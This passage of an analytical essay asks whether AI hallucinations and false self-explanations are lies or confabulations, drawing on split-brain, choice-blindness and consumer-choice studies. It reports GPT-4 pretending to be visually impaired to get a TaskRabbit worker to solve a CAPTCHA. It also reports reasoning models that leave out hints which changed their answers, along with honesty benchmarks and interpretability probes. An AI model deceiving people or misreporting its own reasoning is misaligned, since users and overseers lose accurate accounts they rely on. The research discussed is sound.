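A large trial is a good reason to change one's mind, and the models had no way to check that the researchers had made it up, so moving towards the World Health Organization's view isn't necessarily sycophancy. For this reason, Ren and colleagues kept prompts that claimed new evidence out of MASK. The experiment shows how easily models change their positions, but not that they kept their old views while pretending to agree.

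Once the model has given in, a researcher could test for pretence by asking a question that depends on the fact. If the model agrees that Sydney is the capital but then addresses a letter to the Australian parliament in Canberra, it still has the right answer and can use it. Even so, the model might be inconsistent rather than pretending. The woman who told her doctors that her husband had been cremated and was also a patient on her ward contradicted herself without pretending.

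A chatbot that gives a wrong answer, apologises when challenged and then gives the right one may not have known the right answer all along. It may just tend to back down when challenged. A user can check by challenging right answers too. If the chatbot also apologises for those, its apologies show only that it tends to back down.

### Errors and lies in system cards

Developers often publish a *system card* with a new model, describing tests of its abilities and safety. A card can include both measures of false answers and examples of deception, which are easy to confuse. Kalai and colleagues cite the Claude Opus 4.6 card for its "net score", which adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. A model loses a point for a wrong answer whether or not it knew the right one, so the score can't distinguish an error from a lie.

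Ren and colleagues criticise Anthropic for describing tests of factual accuracy as tests of honesty in 2023. On such tests, a model could appear more honest just by learning more facts. Their MASK benchmark avoids this by measuring the model's beliefs separately.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 describes an apparent deception. GPT-4 pretended to be visually impaired while trying to get a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs). The pretence served a clear goal, and GPT-4 would probably not have claimed poor eyesight if asked neutrally. This is much closer to the known-answer definition than a wrong birthday is, but as Ren and colleagues point out, isolated cases can't show how often models deceive people.

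### Deception-related activity inside the model

Alexander believes that a model knows what it is doing when it makes something up. In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, he writes that researchers who look inside the model at that moment see active features related to deception, so the model fails "an AI lie detector test". A *feature* is a pattern of internal activity that researchers associate with a particular concept.

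He doesn't give figures or describe the experiment. Those details matter because researchers often name a feature after the kinds of text that activate it most. A feature that is active in stories about liars might also be active when a model writes fiction, plays a character or says something it has little support for. Polygraphs have a similar problem, because they measure signs of stress, which a frightened but honest suspect may also show.

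Some of the activity may also serve purposes unrelated to deceit. One reader of Alexander's post pointed out that even a liar has to spell words correctly. A recording of everything that happens during a lie would therefore include some activity that also occurs when the speaker is honest.

Researchers could first compare wrong guesses with lucky right ones. If the feature is equally active in both, it might reflect uncertainty or guessing, since the lucky answers are true. They could then suppress the feature and see what the model outputs instead, using random patterns as a control.

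| What the model does once the feature is suppressed | What this would suggest |
|---|---|
| Reliably gives the right answer | It had been withholding the answer |
| Says that it doesn't know | It had been bluffing |
| Makes up something else | The feature wasn't causing the invention |

Only the first result would support the known-answer definition. Alexander himself doesn't expect that result, because he thinks the model has no better answer and knows only that its guess is unlikely to be right. Even if he is right about the features, they would be evidence of bluffing, not of knowing the right answer.

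The mismatches that Liu and colleagues labelled "deception" don't show that a model was hiding anything. MASK is better suited to this research because it identifies statements that contradict a model's own answers. Ren and colleagues found that changing a model's internal representations could partly improve its honesty in these tests. This suggests that some internal activity affects whether a model states what it believes, but the same activity may not cause invented birthdays.

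Anthropic's research on Claude suggests that at least some invented answers arise differently, when Claude recognises a name and so doesn't say that it lacks the fact. According to *Why AI models hallucinate*, a blog post about the research, Claude's "can't answer" response is active by default, and the researchers could reliably make Claude invent answers by manipulating the circuits involved. Claude doesn't need to have a true answer and reject it for this to happen.

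## Are false explanations of one's own behaviour confabulations?

When Claude names a birthplace it doesn't know, it makes a false statement about the world. Models and people also make false statements about themselves, for example about how they reached an answer. Someone can remember everything they did and still be wrong about why they did it.

Psychologists call these explanations confabulations because they have a lot in common with patients' false memories. Max Coltheart and Martha Turner's definition, which Bortolotti quotes in *Stranger than Fiction*, covers both. They say people confabulate when they don't know or can't access the answer to a question but, instead of saying "I don't know", give an answer without intending to deceive. The question might be "What did you do yesterday?" or "Why did you choose that one?"

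The right answer to a question about why someone did something is the true cause of the behaviour. Suppose a man leaves a party because he is bored but tells the host he is leaving because of a headache. He knows the true cause, so he is lying, and his explanation is a confabulation if the word means knowing the right answer and giving another. If it means saying something false without knowing it, his explanation would count only if he wrongly believed that a headache had made him leave.

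### The chicken and the shovel

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga did much to extend the word "confabulation" to explanations. He studied patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain, like the patient who called a key in his left hand a pen. He describes the tests in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998).

The right half of the brain receives what a person sees on the left and controls the left hand. The left half receives what they see on the right and controls the right hand and, in most people, speech. When Gazzaniga showed these patients a picture on the left, they said they had seen nothing, but they could easily point to an object like the one in the picture.

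In the best-known test, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a snow scene to the right half of a patient's brain and a bird's foot to the left half. The patient then pointed to a matching picture with each hand, choosing a shovel with his left hand to go with the snow and a chicken with his right to go with the foot. When the researchers asked why his left hand was pointing to the shovel, he said the shovel was for cleaning out a chicken shed.

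The half of his brain that answered could see the shovel and had seen the bird's foot, but it had no information about the snow. Gazzaniga writes that it "really did not know" why the hand was pointing there. He calls the ability to produce such explanations the *interpreter*. In a similar test, he flashed the instruction "walk" to the right half of a patient's brain. The patient stood up and, when asked why, said he was going to get a Coke.

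It is hard to say whether these patients "know the right answer". The patient's brain had registered the snow, and he could probably have picked out the snow scene with his left hand. The true cause was stored, but it was accessible only if pointing counts as a way of answering.

Either way, he didn't choose the chicken shed explanation over the snow one. To choose, some part of him would have needed both explanations, and the surgery had cut the connection that would have allowed it. Similarly, if a company's engineers discover a fault and don't tell the press officer, she isn't lying when she says the product is safe. People might say the company knew about the fault, but they wouldn't conclude that she did.

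The patient's quick reply suggests that he didn't notice a gap in his knowledge, although a bluffer can also reply quickly. These patients do report some gaps, since they say they saw nothing when a picture appears on the left. They may notice a gap less easily when something in view suggests an answer, as the shovel and the chicken together did here.

Researchers can also wrongly conclude that the two halves of the brain have shared information. When Gazzaniga flashed "bow" to one half and "arrow" to the other, the patient drew a bow and arrow, which suggested that the halves had combined the words. But when the words were "sky" and "scraper", he drew a sky above a scraping tool instead of a skyscraper, because each half had drawn its own word on the same sheet of paper.

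Gazzaniga thinks that everyone has an interpreter. Some of his evidence comes from a game in which people guess whether a light will appear at the top or bottom of a screen. It appears at the top 80% of the time, at random. Someone who always guesses "top" is right 80% of the time, but people look for a pattern and are right only 68% of the time. They would get the same score by guessing "top" at random on 80% of turns, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. In split-brain patients, the right half of the brain comes to guess "top" every time, while the left half looks for a pattern and always has a theory about it. This shows that people see patterns that aren't there, but it doesn't show that they explain their own behaviour falsely, because their theories are about the light.

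### Explanations from healthy people

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) provides more direct evidence from the clothing studies, in which shoppers favoured the rightmost item but denied that its position had influenced them. In these studies, 378 people judged nightgowns and 52 judged stockings. People chose the rightmost stockings almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position unprompted, and when the interviewer suggested it, people usually gave a worried glance, as if they thought the interviewer was mad.

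In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which hinted at answers to later questions. For example, students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such hints, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers. Those who named Tide said instead that it was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

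People also said that things had influenced them when those things had no effect. Some students watched a film while a power saw made a noise outside. Their ratings of the film were no lower than those of students who watched without the noise, but 55% of them said that the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their own behaviour by applying general theories about what influences behaviour. Their best evidence is that people who only read descriptions of the experiments predicted much the same influences as participants reported. If participants had been observing the causes of their own choices, their reports should have been more accurate than the outsiders' predictions. On this view, people can explain themselves correctly when the real cause is obvious and plausible, but they are still applying a theory that happens to be right.

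The evidence doesn't show that people are always wrong about why they act as they do. The researchers chose situations where they expected mistakes, although they were no better at predicting the real influences. They acknowledge that position or a word pair may have been only part of the cause, so people who gave another reason may have named a more important one. They concede that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Anyone who denied it while suspecting that position had influenced them was closer to lying than to confabulating.

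Bortolotti describes three shoppers who all say they chose the rightmost stockings because they were the brightest. Sylvia chose them because she thought they looked brightest, perhaps because of their position, so she explains her choice correctly even though the stockings weren't brighter. Roberto chose them because of their position and doesn't know it. Swati also chose them because of their position, but she takes "why" as a request for a good reason to choose them, not for the cause of her choice. Only Roberto clearly confabulates. The study doesn't show how many shoppers were like him, though Bortolotti thinks his case is the most plausible reading.

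*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection confuse a decision process with its psychological causes. A shopper might accurately report that she compared the stockings and chose one pair, but not know what made that pair seem best. This is a good reason not to dismiss introspection altogether, but a shopper who says "I chose them because they were softer" is making a claim about a cause, and that claim can still be wrong.

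Roberto fits the known-answer definition even less well than the split-brain patient does. The patient's brain had registered the snow, and he could probably have pointed to it. Position affected Roberto's choice, but his brain need not have recorded position as the reason. A process inside a person can affect their behaviour without being stored as an answer, just as most people digest food without being able to describe the chemistry.

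### People who defend a choice they didn't make

Nisbett and Wilson's results are about groups. Some shoppers who chose the rightmost stockings would have chosen the same pair in any position, and nobody can tell which shoppers those were. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to identify individual false explanations. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006), a reply to critics, presents this method as a way of continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work.

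Researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time. Even with unlimited time and faces that didn't look much alike, they noticed no more than 27%. The researchers call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

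People explained why they had chosen the switched photographs with as much confidence, detail and emotion as they explained their real choices. Some explanations must have been false, such as when someone who had picked a blonde woman said they chose the other woman for her dark hair. Others could only have been about the original choice, such as when someone praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding. That person was drawing on some memory of the real choice, but apparently didn't notice that it contradicted the picture.

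Detection rates differ a lot between experiments. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents rarely noticed a switch at the time, but more than half said afterwards that they had. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* found a similar gap when people had to identify someone. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, people noticed 40.5% of the 264 changes researchers made to their ratings of how sympathetic something was.

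| Experiment | Noticed at the time | Noticed at the time or reported later |
|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, faces | 13% | At most 26% |
| *Self-Relevance*, adolescents | 10–11% | 55–58% |
| *Warnings*, identification | 18.9% | 60.9% |

The later reports are hard to interpret. Someone who has just learned about a trick may claim to have noticed it so as not to look foolish. Or they may have noticed it at the time and kept quiet, since experimenters don't usually ask people to report mistakes.

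Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* that people often notice a switch but don't mention it. They tested 64 people on a computer, without a card trick, and switched 8 of each person's 30 choices. People looked at the switched picture for five seconds before explaining their choice, while a camera measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Afterwards, the researchers told them about the switches and asked which ones they had noticed. People often said they had noticed switches they hadn't mentioned, and their pupils widened more on switched trials whether or not they had reported the switch.

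If this also happens in other choice-blindness experiments, some participants knew that they had chosen the other picture and defended the wrong one anyway. This would be good evidence that, in experiments psychologists cite as examples of confabulation, healthy people sometimes do what the known-answer definition describes. Under the unaware definition, those people would not have been confabulating.

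They weren't necessarily lying either. The researchers' questionnaire let people say they thought that they had pressed the wrong key, or that the switch was part of the experiment. Someone who believes they pressed the wrong key might politely describe what is nice about the picture they see. The pupil measurements don't establish how much people knew, because a pupil can widen in response to something the person hasn't consciously noticed. Grassi and colleagues also found that people's performance depended strongly on the design of the experiment, so the results may not apply to a convincing card trick.

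### Costs and benefits of everyday confabulation

In another of Bortolotti's examples, a company director hires Tim rather than Arya. She says that Tim was more confident and more experienced, but the two candidates were equal and she chose him because of a bias she isn't aware of. She is wrong about why she chose Tim, and she also falsely believes that Arya was less confident and less experienced. Bortolotti regards such further false beliefs as a serious drawback of confabulation. Confabulation doesn't always lead to them, since the shopper was right that her nightgown was the softest.

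Suppose the director then attends a workshop on hiring bias but refuses to believe that she is biased. She now has information that could correct her explanation, so she is closer than Roberto to knowing the right answer. Bortolotti calls cases like hers *motivational* unavailability, and contrasts them with cases where people lack the information and cases where they have it but dismiss it as implausible.

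Bortolotti also thinks everyday confabulation has benefits. It helps people see themselves as competent and consistent, which can keep them motivated. She cites research in which graduates who played down how much their preferences changed were more likely to get desirable job offers. Giving a reason also lets others challenge it. If the director says Tim had more experience, a colleague can compare the two CVs, whereas "I don't know, I just preferred him" might end the conversation.

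Most of this evidence concerns confidence and self-image in general, so it doesn't show that false explanations help people more than honest uncertainty would. Bortolotti accepts that saying "I'm not sure, let's look at the CVs again" would also invite correction. She doesn't think people confabulate *in order* to get these benefits. This matters more for the dispute about definitions, because a benefit can be mistaken for a motive, which can make a false explanation look chosen. The director can feel better about her decision without having picked a flattering explanation over one she knew to be true.

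### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the total, while the other worked out the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together, they produced 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Claude had presumably learned this explanation from text in which people describe how they add. It had learned to do the sum separately, by being trained to predict the next token.

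This is much like what Nisbett and Wilson found. A person who knew nothing about Claude's internal calculations would also have guessed that it carried the 1, so Claude could have given this explanation without access to them. Like Swati, Claude may have taken the question as a request to justify the answer. The schoolbook method does show that 95 is correct, even though Claude apparently didn't use it.

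The known-answer definition doesn't fit. Claude used the two paths internally, but that doesn't mean it had stored a description of them that it could have given instead.

### Reasoning that leaves out the real reason

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can look like a record of what decided the answer. Researchers test whether it is by changing something in the prompt. If the answer changes, they check whether the reasoning mentions what they changed.

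In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose right answer was always option (A). The models then became more likely to choose (A) on a new question, even when it was wrong. They justified the choice with arguments about the question itself and almost never mentioned the pattern. Biasing the prompt in this and other ways lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 tasks.

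Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which were not trained to reason as later models were. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with that training. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was (A). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint than when it mentioned it, so Claude wasn't simply keeping its reasoning short.

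Researchers can run the same model on the same question with and without the hint to see whether the hint changes its answer, whereas Nisbett and Wilson couldn't have the same shopper choose again with no memory of the first time. Researchers still need to run each version several times, because a model's answer can also change by chance.

An explanation that leaves something out isn't always false. If a model gives three sound arguments for (A) without mentioning the professor, those arguments may still have contributed to its answer. The explanation is clearly false if the model claims that only those arguments led to its answer, or invents a fact to support that answer.

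The model also has easier access to the hint than the shoppers had to position, because the hint is written in the prompt and the model can repeat it. But a model that can repeat the professor's opinion may not detect that the opinion changed its answer. Nearly all of Nisbett and Wilson's students could recall the word pairs, but they still didn't give the pairs as their reason for saying "Tide". To show that a model was hiding the hint's influence, researchers would need evidence that it had identified the influence and left it out of its explanation for a reason.

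### Planting a concept and asking about it

A correct self-explanation doesn't prove that a model has access to its internal states, because a plausible explanation can be correct by luck. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested for this access by changing a model's internal activity without changing its input text.

He first recorded the pattern of activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then steered the model with it during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed a planted thought and, if so, what the thought was about. In one successful run, the model reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. Nothing in the conversation suggested loudness, so a model relying only on the text would have had to guess it from thousands of possible topics.

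A planted pattern makes a model more likely to talk about the concept, so naming the concept isn't enough to show that the model noticed the pattern. If the model started writing about shouting, it could read its own words and work out what the researchers had planted. Lindsey therefore looked for cases where the model reported something unusual before mentioning the concept. He also ran the test with nothing planted, to see whether the model would claim to notice something anyway.

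Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, even when the pattern was at the best strength and in the best place. It made no false claims in 100 runs with nothing planted, which is good evidence that the planted activity caused some of its reports. The experiment provides little evidence about whether the model can describe ordinary processes such as addition.

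Later work has supported the basic result but narrowed it. In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), Ely Hahami and colleagues got the same 20% success rate with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, but its performance fell sharply when they worded the question differently or let it pick the concept from a list. It was better at judging which of four strengths the planted pattern had, with up to 70% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. In *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* (2026), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found that open models could detect that something was unusual but couldn't reliably identify it, and often named a common, concrete thing instead, such as an apple.

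A reply like that can be partly a real report and partly a confabulation. The model's internal state causes it to say that something is there, but "apple" is only a plausible way to finish the sentence. Similarly, someone may wake with a real feeling of dread and blame the wrong event for it.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He made it look as though the model had replied "bread" to a sentence about a crooked painting, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word a mistake. But if he planted the concept of bread in the model's activity from before the reply, it more often accepted the word as intended, and could make up a reason for it. The visible conversation was the same in both cases, so the model's answer depended partly on its earlier activity. When it gave a false reason, it was responding to false evidence about what it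 had meant to say, and it had no way of recognising that the evidence was false.

### How far the comparison with people goes

Split-brain patients, shoppers and models can all explain their behaviour fluently without using information about the process that caused it. In each case, an outsider with the same general knowledge could have made up the same explanation. Researchers can therefore test whether a model has special access to itself by checking whether a second model can explain the first one's answers just as well from the text alone. If it can, the first model's explanations are not evidence that it introspected.

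The comparison is weaker on belief. Hirstein requires a confabulator to believe the claim, and people's later behaviour can show that they do. Grassi and colleagues note that earlier choice-blindness studies reported lasting effects, such as people coming to prefer an option they had first rejected. Claude's later behaviour gives no similar evidence that it believes its account of carrying the 1, since it will presumably use the same two paths the next time it answers a sum directly.

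People also have a reputation to protect, which may be why some deny that an item's position affected their choice, or don't mention that a picture was switched. A model's training may give it a similar tendency to sound reasonable, but researchers have to test for that rather than assume it whenever an explanation sounds like something an embarrassed person would say.
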